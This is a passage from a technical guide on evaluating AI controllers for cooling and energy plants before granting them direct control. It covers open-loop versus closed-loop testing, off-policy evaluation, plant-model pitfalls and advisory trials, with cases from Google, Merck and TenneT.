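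*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic result on how these errors compound. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then over *T* steps the imitator's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε.

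For a day of five-minute steps, *T* is 288. An AI that is wrong in one step in a thousand would make about 0.3 mistakes a day if its mistakes did not affect later steps. If its first mistake took the plant into conditions where every later step was also wrong, it would average about 38 wrong steps a day, compared with the bound of 83.

This is a worst case, and mistakes do less harm in many plants. Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T* under two conditions. First, the expert must be able to recover from any single mistake within a few steps, which is often true of a room or a water loop. Second, the error rate must be measured in situations that the imitator has caused. An open-loop trial can't provide that error rate, because the AI doesn't affect the plant.

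Their training method, DAgger, uses the second condition. The imitator takes control for a while, the expert says what they would have done at each point, and the imitator retrains on the combined records. In an energy plant, this requires either letting the AI act or using a plant model. DAgger doesn't fully solve the problem, because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method avoids the quadratic growth, even if the learner can question the expert.

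For continuous actions such as valve positions, Simchowitz and colleagues showed that the errors can grow exponentially. Their proof starts from two plants, each with an expert whose behaviour would destabilise the other plant, and a learner without enough data to tell which plant it has. If the learner knew how its plant responds, it could avoid the exponential growth, although the methods might take too much computing to be practical. This is a good theoretical reason to do the step test.

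The same study compared several learned controllers with one that did nothing, on a difficult but stable simulated system. Doing nothing produced larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and it ended up performing better than every learned controller. A plant that settles by itself can therefore be worse off with a controller that has learned from good examples than with no control.

### Evidence from automated driving

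Driving research offers the best evidence on how well open-loop scores predict a program's performance once it is in control, because researchers have tested many of the same programs both ways. In the open-loop test, a program plans a path from recorded sensor data and is scored on how far that path is from the one the human driver took. In the closed-loop test, the program drives, almost always in a simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls the closed-loop test the more faithful measure and notes that safety concerns confine it to simulation.

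Open-loop scores agree poorly with driving performance. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that a network with very low prediction error could be catastrophically bad at driving, while one with a fairly high error could drive well. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 models on harder routes, using a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. Two open-loop measures that earlier researchers had designed to predict driving had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score, and the weaker one accounted for about 5% of the variation between models.

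Aich and colleagues did better by giving more weight to errors where the model's output was uncertain. They measured this uncertainty by running each model several times with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much its outputs varied. The correlation rose to 0.69, and to 0.80 when they compared several separately trained networks instead. In one real-world test with a small remote-controlled car, though, a plain average error predicted the driving score better than the weighted one. A plant team could try something similar by training several copies of the AI and first examining the gaps between AI and operator setpoints where the copies' outputs differ.

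*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving programs tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Among seven programs, the one closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score, and the one with the best driving score was fourth closest. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean perfect prediction, but the seven pairs of numbers in its table give about −0.14. With so few programs, neither figure differs reliably from zero.

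An open-loop score called PDMS, which estimates consequences, worked better. It simulates each planned path for four seconds and checks whether the car would hit anything, leave the road or fail to make progress. Among eight programs, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.90. The main exception was the most cautious program, which ranked third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that small delays compound, as when a slightly slow car misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time. Eight programs are a small sample, and Aich and colleagues found that the same kind of score predicted driving less well than their own measure in their simulator. Still, engineers can apply the idea to plants by using a plant model to predict the next hour under each proposed setpoint, then scoring the prediction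 as well as the distance from the operator's setpoint.

Open-loop error is probably a safer basis for comparing versions of one AI than for comparing different kinds. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell as the models in one family grew larger, but this pattern did not hold between families. There are exceptions even within a family. In *Lao Siji* (2026), longer training on recorded driving produced the lowest open-loop error of its group but also added the most failures in which the car was at fault.

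Open-loop tests seem able to catch very bad controllers. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five driving programs, and the one furthest from the human path drove worst, although the closest did not drive best. In Wang, Jiang and colleagues' table, the program furthest from the human path also drove worst.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a cooling plant. Other drivers react to a car within a second, and a car that drifts out of its lane doesn't return by itself. Water and air temperatures mostly settle, so small errors may do less harm. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons why the scores disagree, and two of them apply to any controller. An open-loop score covers only the situations that the expert created, and it penalises good alternatives to what the expert did. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out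 that an open-loop test also can't measure recovery from a mistake, which is what a plant operator judging an AI would most want to know about.

### Why the log cannot show a saving

An open-loop trial measures how much energy the plant uses under its existing control, but not how much it would use under the AI. It therefore can't measure the difference between the two, which is the energy the AI would save.

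Calculating how much power the plant would have used at the AI's setpoint is risky because small errors can reverse the answer. Suppose the chiller draws 100 kW and the pump 10 kW. If raising the water from 7 °C to 8 °C makes the chiller 3% more efficient, it saves about 3 kW. If the coils then need 5% more water, the pump draws an extra 1.6 kW and the plant still uses less power overall. If they need 10% more, the pump draws an extra 3.3 kW and the saving is gone. The water stays at 7 °C throughout the trial, so nobody can measure how much more the coils would need at 8 °C.

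Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate a new policy's results from records of an old one. Its simplest form gives each recorded outcome a weight:

*weight = probability that the AI would choose this action / probability that the operators chose it*

Suppose the operators chose 8 °C on 20 of 100 similar afternoons and 7 °C on the other 80. To estimate energy use under an AI that would always choose 8 °C, we give each of the 20 afternoons a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the other 80 a weight of zero, so the estimate is the average of the 20. This works if the operators' reasons for choosing between 7 °C and 8 °C had nothing to do with energy use or were recorded in the log. If they chose 8 °C when they knew the building would be half empty, those afternoons would have used less energy anyway.

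The method needs overlap, meaning the operators must sometimes have done what the AI would do in the same conditions. If they never chose 8 °C, calculating the weight requires dividing by zero, and a longer trial would not fix this. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) states formally that if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took in some situation, no amount of data from the old policy identifies the reward that follows.

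Partial overlap also shrinks quickly over a sequence of decisions. If operators choose afresh every hour, with a 20% chance of 8 °C each time, they will hold 8 °C for eight hours on average once in 390,625 afternoons. Operators tend to repeat their choices, which makes long runs more common, but there is still less evidence for longer periods.

*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) adds that overlap is hard to get when actions are continuous or when many measurements describe the situation. Suppose engineers sort a trial's hours by five load bands, five outdoor temperature bands, three humidity bands, three chiller states and four times of day. That makes 900 combinations, but a four-week trial has only 672 hours.

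Some software still returns an estimate when overlap fails. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), the weighted estimate then describes a restricted version of the new policy that takes only actions found in the records. A report might therefore give the value of a more cautious AI than the one to be installed. Analysts can instead drop the cases without overlap, but *DOLCE* (2025) warns that this usually changes the population that the answer describes. The dropped cases are those where the AI would do something new, and only those cases could produce a new kind of saving.

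The hardest case is an incumbent that always does the same thing in the same situation, such as a fixed 7 °C setpoint or an automatic loop. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) says that existing methods become severely ineffective there. Its solution relies on the randomness of users' clicks, which a chiller doesn't have. Plants with several operators have some overlap if, for example, one operator prefers 7 °C and another 7.6 °C under the same conditions, although this disagreement also makes it harder for an AI to match them.

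The hotel project's fitted Q evaluation always produces an estimate, because it extrapolates to actions that nobody took. Its errors also accumulate from round to round. With later rewards counting for 2% less per step, a constant error of 0.1 per step builds up to 0.1/0.02 = 5, the error at which the hotel team discards a version's scores. Extrapolation can produce much larger errors. In one earlier training run for the project's second hotel, the critic's predictions reached −34,000 before the team limited the training objective, although actual returns in the later replay were only around −30.

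That replay ran sixty days of recorded data through the hotel's computer in two and a half days, with the newer agent learning as it went. It was useful for debugging. Ali and colleagues found that the original design's critic became stuck at its limit, and they used the gap between predicted and realised returns to choose a training setting. But the replay was in effect a shadow run at 24 times normal speed, because the agent's proposals could not change the room temperatures recorded under the existing loop.

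Ali and colleagues' conclusion that the agent is fit to take control is therefore open to doubt. A replay can show that the software runs, that training doesn't go wrong and that the outputs look sensible. But an agent could pass all of these tests and still be unstable, as the valve example shows. A step test and a gain check on a few rooms would make the claim much stronger.

### How ordinary records mislead a plant model

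If the log contains no evidence about 8 °C, a plant model built from the records may not reliably predict what would happen at that temperature, because records from a plant under control can fit several contradictory models equally well.

In the valve example, the operator always moves the valve by 0.4 times the deviation, so the records show only that 70% of each deviation remains after a step. All three of these models reproduce the records exactly.

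| What the model assumes about the valve | Share remaining without control | Cooling per point (°C) | Factor under the operator | Predicted factor under the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cools, as it really does | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| It has no effect | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| It warms the room | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

More weeks of the same records would fit all three models just as well. If the operator sometimes departs from the habit, the analyst has some evidence for choosing among the models, and a step test shows at once which one is correct.

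Process engineers have known for decades that plant records can misrepresent the effect of a control action. In a distillation column, sending more condensed liquid back to the top, called reflux, makes the product purer. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) describes a column whose records showed higher reflux with lower purity, because the controller and the operators raised the reflux whenever purity was low. It recommends checking the plant's records for whether each loop was in automatic or manual mode before fitting a model.

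The hotel project's first simulator also learned wrong relationships from ordinary records. On some units it associated open valves with hot rooms, and on most units the valve had no effect on the predicted temperature. Valve opening and energy use rose together in the hotel's records, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.97, but in the simulator the correlation was −0.19. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, so an agent could learn that more cooling uses less energy.

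One agent trained in the simulator made no progress in 600,000 steps because the simulator hardly responded to its actions. Ali and colleagues corrected the energy prediction with a rule that fixed its sign, which cut the error over six hours to about a sixth of its previous size. They eventually gave up the simulator. Every remedy that worked for the agents had pulled them back towards situations in the records, where they didn't need a simulator. In an early comparison in a simulator of this type, the agent used 90.2% of the energy used in a historical run, and Ali and colleagues rightly treat that figure as a result about the simulator.

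A model can forecast temperatures well and still be poor at predicting the effect of a changed setpoint. In *ThermoForce*, Yifan Wang (2026) ran pairs of building simulations that were identical except for a change of 1 to 3 °C in the thermostat setting, so the difference between the two runs was the true effect of the change. In the Chicago heating tests, a simple thermal model fitted to ordinary operating data gave the best temperature forecasts, with a typical error of 0.76 °C, but its error in predicting the effect of a changed setting was 1.36 °C, nearly twice that of Wang's own model. In the Phoenix cooling tests, where its forecasts were also poor, it got the direction of the effect right only 1% of the time. Its error there equalled that of a forecaster that ignores the controls, so the effects it predicted were probably tiny as well as in the wrong direction.

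*Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a large general-purpose forecasting model. The model was given 21 days of simulated data from a house whose heat pump was under normal control. It forecast the room temperature accurately, but when the planned supply temperature was shifted by 6 °C, the forecast hardly changed. The paper measures this with the *response gain*, the slope of the predicted effects against the real ones. The gain should be 1, and it is close to 0 for a model that ignores the controls.

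Giving the model more days of normal operation improved its forecasts but not its response gain, which suggests that a longer shadow run may not be enough to learn a plant's response. The response gain approached 1 only when the history included large, irregular, deliberate changes to the supply temperature. Training the model beforehand on other buildings reduced the need for such changes but didn't remove it.

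Deliberate changes use extra energy and reduce comfort, but they can be brief. Wang's model needed one to three days of them. Most of these results come from simulated buildings, where every other influence is known exactly, so a real plant may need more. A practical minimum is to build the model without one set of deliberate changes and then check that it predicts their effect, since an accurate forecast of an ordinary week would prove very little.

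### What closed-loop tests on a plant model add

Once engineers have a plant model that responds correctly, they can let the AI control the model. Each setpoint then changes the next readings, so the test can reveal oscillation, compounding errors and failures to recover. In the valve example, the growing swings would be obvious within two simulated hours. CERN ran this kind of test with a model driven by live data.

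The result depends on the model's accuracy. If the valve's modelled effect is 0.25 °C per point, half its true value, the AI with a gain of 4 has a factor of −0.1 and looks excellent. Testing across the whole range of effects that the measurements allow addresses this problem. With an effect anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 °C per point, the factor runs from −0.7 to −1.5, and the AI fails the test at the upper end.

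The AI should also be tested on a different model from the one it trained on. Amusat, Grbcic and colleagues (2026), in *An Online Machine Learning Multi-resolution Optimization Framework for Energy System Design*, argue that no single model of a complex energy plant suits both optimisation and verification. Models for optimisation are simple enough to solve quickly, and they usually leave out start-up, switching between modes and the limits of valves and pumps. In the heating plant Amusat and colleagues studied, a heat pump had to run for at least 30 minutes once started and stay off for at least 10 once stopped. An AI trained without those rules might try to stop the heat pump after five minutes, and only the more detailed model would show the result.

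Pass marks need the same care when engineers move them from one test to another. *Comfortably Stuck* notes that closed-loop driving tests had adopted a comfort check whose limits came from human driving sampled ten times a second, and that earlier work had not checked whether it still measured the same thing. Similarly, a limit on setpoint reversals per hour set from one-minute plant data may be too easy to meet in a simulator with five-minute steps.

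A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces part of the simulation with real equipment, usually the computer and network connection that the AI will use. In *AI-empowered online control optimization for enhanced efficiency and robustness*, Xie, Shan and colleagues (2025) ran their optimiser on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and connected it to a real-time simulation of a Hong Kong cooling plant with 21 chillers. Every five minutes, the optimiser read data from the simulated plant, searched for the best condenser-side water temperatures and sent them as setpoints.

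The most useful results concern timing and the handling of failures. With a detailed physical model inside the optimiser, one search took 6.9 minutes, longer than the five minutes available. Replacing parts of that model with small neural networks cut the time to 0.6 minutes. The team also sent faulty setpoints and interrupted the connection. The simulated plant's controller rejected setpoints more than two standard deviations from their recent average and treated 20 minutes without an update as a lost connection. In both cases, it switched to a formula based on expert knowledge and kept the plant running, with some fluctuation.

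Those tests lasted three simulated hours on one typical summer day, so they did not cover all conditions. After several hours of nearly constant setpoints, for example, the standard deviation would be close to zero and the controller might reject a sensible change. A longer test with a calm night followed by a hot morning would show whether this happens.

The reported energy saving of 7.66% is much weaker evidence. Xie and colleagues trained the optimiser's neural networks on 60,000 data points from the same plant model that they then used in place of a real plant in the test. The networks' average errors were below 0.3%, so the optimiser had an almost perfect model of its plant, which it would not have in a real building. The saving was also measured against fixed setpoints, and a well-tuned rule might have achieved some of it. The figure shows that the optimiser can find savings in the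 model, but the test could not detect errors in how the model represents the pumps.

Using real hardware in the tests doesn't change this, because the water is still simulated. The tests can find many faults before anyone takes a risk, and they are the right place to simulate a lost connection or a chiller trip. But a real valve may stick, or a lower-level loop may react in a way that nobody modelled. The first evidence of such problems comes when someone applies one of the AI's setpoints to the plant.

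## Letting operators apply the AI's recommendations by hand

In advisory mode, an operator can enter the AI's recommended setpoints by hand. If the AI recommends 8 °C and the operator enters it, the water gets warmer, and engineers can measure how much more water the coils need. But the operator chooses which recommendations to apply, so the results depend on the operator's choices as well as the AI's recommendations.

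### What hand-applied setpoints can show

Each applied recommendation is a small experiment that can reveal a stuck valve, a fast loop that reacts badly to the new setpoint, or a pump that reaches full speed sooner than the plant model predicted. Even a few afternoons at 8 °C also begin to give the records the overlap between operators' and AI setpoints that off-policy evaluation needs. The risk is low because a recommendation has no effect on the plant unless someone applies it.

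Advisory mode is a poor test of stability, though, because people rarely apply recommendations exactly or immediately. In the earlier valve example, an AI with a gain of 4 makes the temperature deviation grow by 10% at every step. An operator who applies half of each recommended valve move reduces the gain to 2. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 0.9 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.1, so it almost disappears in one step. The temperature would therefore settle quickly during the trial but become unstable once the AI had full control.

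Late action can have the opposite effect. Applying every move one step late has the same result as the command delay in that example, so an AI that would be stable in direct control may look unstable in the trial.

### How the operators' choices distort the result

Suppose the AI makes one recommendation a day for 100 days. On each of the 50 mild days, the plant normally uses 1,000 kWh, and following the advice saves 40 kWh. On each of the 50 hot days, it normally uses 2,000 kWh, and following the advice wastes 80 kWh. The operators are wary in hot weather, so they accept the advice on 40 mild days and 10 hot ones.

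On the days when operators accept the AI's advice, it saves 1,600 kWh and wastes 800 kWh, a net saving of 1.3%. If the AI controlled the plant every day, it would save 2,000 kWh and waste 4,000 kWh, so the plant would use 1.3% more energy than before. The trial result is therefore correct for the operators and the AI working together, but has the wrong sign for the AI alone.

Comparing the accepted days with the rejected ones is even more misleading, because weather accounts for nearly all of the difference in energy use. The plant averages 1,184 kWh on accepted days and 1,800 kWh on rejected days, so the advice appears to save 34%.

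Operators also learn from the advice, which changes the baseline. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators at Google's data centres said they had learned from an AI recommendation system to spread the cooling load across more equipment. This helps the plant, but operators will probably keep using the better method when the recommendations are turned off, so a later comparison with "normal operation" would miss part of the AI's contribution.

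### What to record for each recommendation

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Recommendations applied / recommendations shown | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Share applied | (new setpoint − old setpoint) / (recommended setpoint − old setpoint) | A move from 7.0 to 7.5 °C when the AI recommended 8.0 °C is 50% |
| Delay to action | Time from display to the first move towards the recommendation | 25 minutes |
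| Override reason | Why the operator rejected or altered the recommendation | Pump under repair |

The acceptance rate depends heavily on what engineers count. Consecutive recommendations of the same setpoint should count once, like an episode of disagreement in the shadow run. A recommendation to keep the current setpoint shouldn't count at all, since doing nothing would look like acceptance. The trial plan also has to state how much of a recommended change operators must make for it to count as accepted, perhaps 80%, and how long they have to respond. Engineers should record unanswered recommendations separately from rejected ones and include them in the delay figures as delays longer than the time limit, because leaving them out makes the operators look faster than they were.

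Operators would have made some of the accepted moves anyway. To estimate how many, use the log from the earlier shadow run, which records how often operators moved towards a proposal they couldn't see. If they did so within an hour 30% of the time in shadow mode and 75% of the time in advisory mode, the display accounts for about 45 percentage points of the acceptance rate.

Operators can pick their reason for overriding a recommendation from a short list and add a comment. If they have to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation, accepting is quicker, and the acceptance rate will probably rise. Also asking for reasons after a random sample of acceptances reduces this effect and shows whether operators checked the advice before applying it.

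A high acceptance rate can mean that the advice is good or that operators are over-relying on it, accepting it without judging it. To tell these apart, blinded reviewers can judge a sample of recommendations, and engineers can calculate separate acceptance rates for the sound and unsound ones. If operators accept 90% of the sound recommendations and 80% of the unsound ones, they reject only one unsound recommendation in five.

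### Assigning advice periods at random

A fair comparison requires engineers to choose at random when operators see the AI's recommendations. They might pair neighbouring working days and toss a coin to decide on which day of each pair to display them. The AI runs and logs its recommendations on both days. The analysis must include every day on which recommendations were displayed, even days on which the operators rejected them all, because dropping those days would bring back the bias that random assignment removed.

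After correction for weather and load, the difference in energy use between advice days and hidden days is the effect of showing the advice. A further calculation gives the effect of applying it:

*effect of applying = effect of showing / (share of time at the recommended setpoint on advice days − same share on hidden days)*

Suppose showing operators the AI's advice cuts energy use by 2%, and they are at the recommended setpoint 50% of the time on days when they see the advice and 10% on days when it is hidden. Showing the advice raises the time spent at the recommended setpoint by 40 percentage points, so applying it saves 2% / 0.4 = 5%. This calculation assumes that showing the advice affects energy use only through the setpoint, which is false if operators also become more attentive when they see it. The 5% covers only the recommendations that operators applied because they saw them.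 It excludes the ones they rejected, which an AI in control would also carry out.

Such a trial takes longer than most projects have time for. Suppose daily energy use still varies by 6% after the corrections, and the days are independent. With 14 advice days and 14 hidden days, the standard error is 6% × √(1/14 + 1/14) = 2.3%, so a real saving of 3% would be hard to distinguish from none. Reducing the standard error to 1% would take 72 days of each kind.

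Effects also carry over from one day to the next. A building stores heat, so engineers should leave out data from the first few hours after each switch. What operators learn from the advice lasts much longer. If their setpoints are closer to the AI's on hidden days than they were in the shadow run, the operators have probably drifted towards the AI, and the comparison will understate the value of the advice. Engineers can avoid this by comparing the plant with a similar one that never receives advice, if one is available.

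### Four days in April

A short trial can also give misleading results if it falls in an unusual season. Granderson, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Diagnostics and Model-based Optimization*, tested a tool called PlantInsight at two plants that cool a US university campus. Once a day, the tool forecast the next day's load and weather, then used a physics-based model of the plant to recommend the temperature of the water flowing from the cooling towers to the chillers that would minimize total energy use. Colder water makes the chillers more efficient but takes more fan power in the towers. The plants normally held this water at 22.2 °C.

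Operators applied the recommended setpoints by hand for four days in April, and the plant used 5,436 kWh (17%) less electricity than expected. In a simulation of a whole year, the tool saved 1.38%.

The difference comes mostly from the weather. When the air is cool and dry, the towers can make much colder water for little extra fan power, and the simulated savings exceeded 10% for about six months of the year. But the campus needs little cooling in those months. In summer, when the plants use most of their electricity, humid air limits how cold the towers can make the water.

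The percentage is more misleading than the energy figure. The simulated year's consumption was about 31.5 million kWh, and 17% of that would be 5.4 million kWh, around 12 times the simulated saving of 435,000 kWh. Repeating the four days' saving in kWh throughout the year gives about 496,000 kWh, which is much closer, though partly by luck because the saving changes from month to month. A report on a short trial should therefore give the saving in kWh and the share of annual consumption that falls in similar weather.

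The April result agreed with the simulation for April, which gives the model some support, but it couldn't test the summer months, which matter most for the yearly total. The model met its accuracy target for only three of the six chillers. The 17% is also uncertain, because the expected consumption for the four days came from a line fitted to the previous two months' cooling load and electricity use, with no allowance for weather.

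The test ended because chillers needed repairs, the plants were changing over to summer and term-time conditions, and the staff had other urgent projects. Although the saving was small, Granderson and colleagues estimate that the tool would pay for itself in 1.4 years.

### Before-and-after tests at coal plants and at Merck

*DeepThermal*, by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, presents a reinforcement learning system of the same name that advises on burning coal in power stations. Its policy chooses 30 to 50 settings, such as valve positions. They trained it offline on one to two years of operating records, and also on a simulator learned from those records so that it could explore actions operators had not taken. They discarded simulated steps where a little noise in the inputs changed the prediction a lot, and reduced the reward for steps unlike anything in the records.

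Four large coal plants in China use the system, according to Zhan and colleagues. In the tests they describe, an operator adjusted the boiler's controls to follow the policy's recommendations for 60 to 90 minutes. The published results come from one plant, in Nanning, at three loads.

| Load | Largest rise in combustion efficiency |
|---|---|
| 270 MW | 0.52 percentage points |
| 290 MW | 0.31 percentage points |
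| 310 MW | 0.48 percentage points |

These gains would matter if they lasted, since Zhan and colleagues calculate that improving combustion by 0.5% saves a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. Nitrogen oxide levels stayed fairly steady, and three other signs of cleaner burning improved, including the carbon left in the ash. But each figure is the largest rise above the starting value during the test, and a reading that only fluctuates will also rise above its starting value at some point in an hour. The tests didn't include comparable hours without the AI's advice, so they can't show how much of the rise came from the AI or whether it would last for a week.

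The drug company Merck ran a longer advisory trial at its site in West Point, Pennsylvania, where four connected plants supply chilled water. For a month in spring 2021, staff at one plant reviewed the AI's setpoints and applied them by hand. When they didn't make a change, they explained why, and the vendor, Phaidra, used the explanations to improve the AI. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) reports 16.2% less energy use than under the plant's standard control sequence, 70.5% better temperature stability and 50.9% less unnecessary equipment running time.

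Merck then approved automatic control for all four plants. By the end of 2022 the AI was in control 84% of the time on average, but Phaidra concedes that the results were "not as significant" as in the manual trial. The company attributes this to a lack of coordination between the plants, and in early 2023 it added another AI to balance the load among them.

That explanation is plausible, and it casts doubt on the original 16.2%. A single plant on a shared loop can look more efficient if the other three take over the difficult part of the load, so the trial should have measured the whole site. The season and the operators' filtering could also have raised the figure. Phaidra's account doesn't separate these causes, but Merck's experience is a good reason not to use an advisory result to predict closed-loop performance.

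### Google's move from advice to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. They told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the same savings were possible without the manual work. By August 2018, an AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

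Every five minutes, the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and it selects the combination it expects to use the least energy within its safety constraints. It sends these actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them before applying them.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence, and both the AI and the local system check the remaining ones against separate lists of constraints. The cloud-based AI and the site stay in constant communication, and software monitors the plant for constraint violations. After a violation, the system switches to a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevents sudden changes. Ordinary control rules are available as a fallback, and operators can override the AI at any time. Google also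 restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

The energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao say the system improved because it had more data. The change in seasons over those nine months may also have contributed. One operator praised the AI for using winter conditions to make colder water.

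These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much more direct control saved than the recommendations did. Gamble and Gao give no saving for the recommendation system, and they don't say whether the historical baseline includes the period when operators were following its recommendations. The operators' complaint is better evidence of what direct control added, because they valued the advice but didn't want to keep applying it by hand.

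### Advisory tools in grid control rooms

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect at substations, but there are too many possible arrangements to search by hand. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), proposed an assistant for a related problem, choosing generator voltage setpoints. Operators were to verify each suggestion before using it, but the tests used only a simulated 14-node grid. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration tool that searches for several sets of switching actions when a grid becomes unsafe, checks whether the grid could then survive the loss of a component, and leaves the decision to the operator.

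An AI's recommendations can fail if the forecast behind them is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) made switching plans for a simulated grid and then changed the wind power, for example by raising it 25% in the east and lowering it 25% in the west. More than 75% of the switching actions still reduced overloads compared with doing nothing, but a few made them much worse. An operator looking at the original forecast could not recognise those few, so Fuxjäger and colleagues suggest that the assistant test its plans against other forecasts.

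The GridOptions tool is in use at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain that it covers nine substations in a part of the 110 kV grid with little spare capacity. Operators use it the evening before, when they check whether the next day's forecast would overload any lines. The full method has four stages:

1. It calculates the power flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations at each time of day, including the flows after a component fails.
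2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for the longest.
3. It combines these into plans for the day that trade line loading against the amount of switching.
4. It selects 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another and checks them with the simulator that TenneT uses in normal operation.

The tool shows the plans in a table, and the operator picks one or none. It does not use a learned policy, although the developers are considering machine learning to speed up the calculations.

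The first version in the control room did less than this. Viebahn and colleagues gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, because calculating new ones every evening would have taken too long and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before they could trust it. They planned to revise the list about once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators. In calculations for forecast conditions, simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. Checking the plans against real-time data was left for future work.

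The tool lets users compare plans and see the predicted flow on each line and which switches would change. Users can't enter a plan of their own to compare with the tool's, and the tool gives no measure of uncertainty, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). It can't carry out any switching. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that showing the evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, because the operator has to choose between them instead of simply accepting a recommendation. The design is sensible, but they report no measurements of how operators' choices changed.

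Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. They often consulted forecasts and planning tools, but these frequently failed to match real-time conditions, so the operators had to check manually and run further studies. In one case, congestion appeared that no forecast had predicted. A single day of observation can't show how common this is, but it suggests that forecast quality may limit a recommendation tool more than the quality of its search.

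Some grid tools act without an operator carrying out each step. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, uses an AI tool that selects and activates control energy (the reserve power that balances supply and demand) while operators keep an overview.

### Whether the benefits of advice last

In an interview for Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, the engineer Umesh Mathur says that advisory real-time optimisers in refineries and petrochemical plants, which don't pass their results to an MPC layer, "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits". The interview gives no data for this claim, so it is one experienced engineer's opinion. The experience of Google's operators and the end of the PlantInsight test are consistent with it, since in both cases the advice depended on staff time.

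The time this takes depends on how often the advice comes. If a recommendation came every five minutes and took two minutes to check, the checking would take 9.6 hours a day. PlantInsight made one recommendation a day, and operators using GridOptions make one main decision each evening. Mathur's claim is therefore most convincing for frequent adjustments that each bring a small gain, and much weaker for a few large decisions that a person would have to make anyway.

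There are also reasons to keep people in charge even where this reduces savings. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that control rooms should introduce AI in small steps, so that operators can learn how it behaves, and should consider more independent forms only after the tool has proved reliable. Operators can also use facts that the AI lacks, such as a planned repair. Both benefits depend on operators having time to think about each recommendation, because those who accept everything just to keep up add delay without applying their own judgement.

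### Noticing that an automatic controller is wrong

In advisory mode, a bad recommendation has no effect unless an operator applies it. Once the controller acts automatically, operators have to notice a bad setpoint and stop it, which is harder.

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow operator*, describe an accident at a plant in Nanjing that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. An engineer's calibration left an important reading about 2.6% below its true value, and the plant's MPC controller responded to the false reading. The operators left the controller on until an indicator fell below 97% and set off an alarm. They then took over, but their corrections were slow, and the indicator fell below 92%, the level at which production must stop. The accident lasted six hours and seriously affected the steelworks that used the oxygen.

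Yang and colleagues later tested how quickly operators could recognise such errors. Of two novices with similar initial skills, one trained with software built on an MPC controller and the other with the plant's chief operator. In three simulated changes of oxygen output, the controller began to make wrong decisions at preset times, and each novice had to switch it off and finish the task by hand.

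The fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the wrong decision. The controller acts every 30 seconds, so it had time for three more moves. Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the plant's slow response, which means a wrong decision takes a while to show in the readings. The novice who had trained with the software took over sooner and scored higher, but with one person in each group, the difference could as easily be due to the person as to the training.

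Operators in a real control room would probably take longer than 114 seconds to catch a mistake. The novices' task was to catch the controller's mistakes, while an operator on shift may have watched it work correctly for months. In a cooling plant, two minutes at the wrong water temperature may do little harm. Where a wrong setpoint can cause damage faster than that, a watching operator is not enough protection, and the safety envelope has to block the setpoint before it reaches the plant.

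## Deciding whether the AI may act

By the end of the trial, a team may have a log, blind reviews, replays of disturbances, a step test and some weeks of advice applied by hand. The decision is usually conditional, so the team has to settle which setpoints the AI may change, by how much and in which conditions, and what would make the team withdraw that permission.

### Conditions that must all hold

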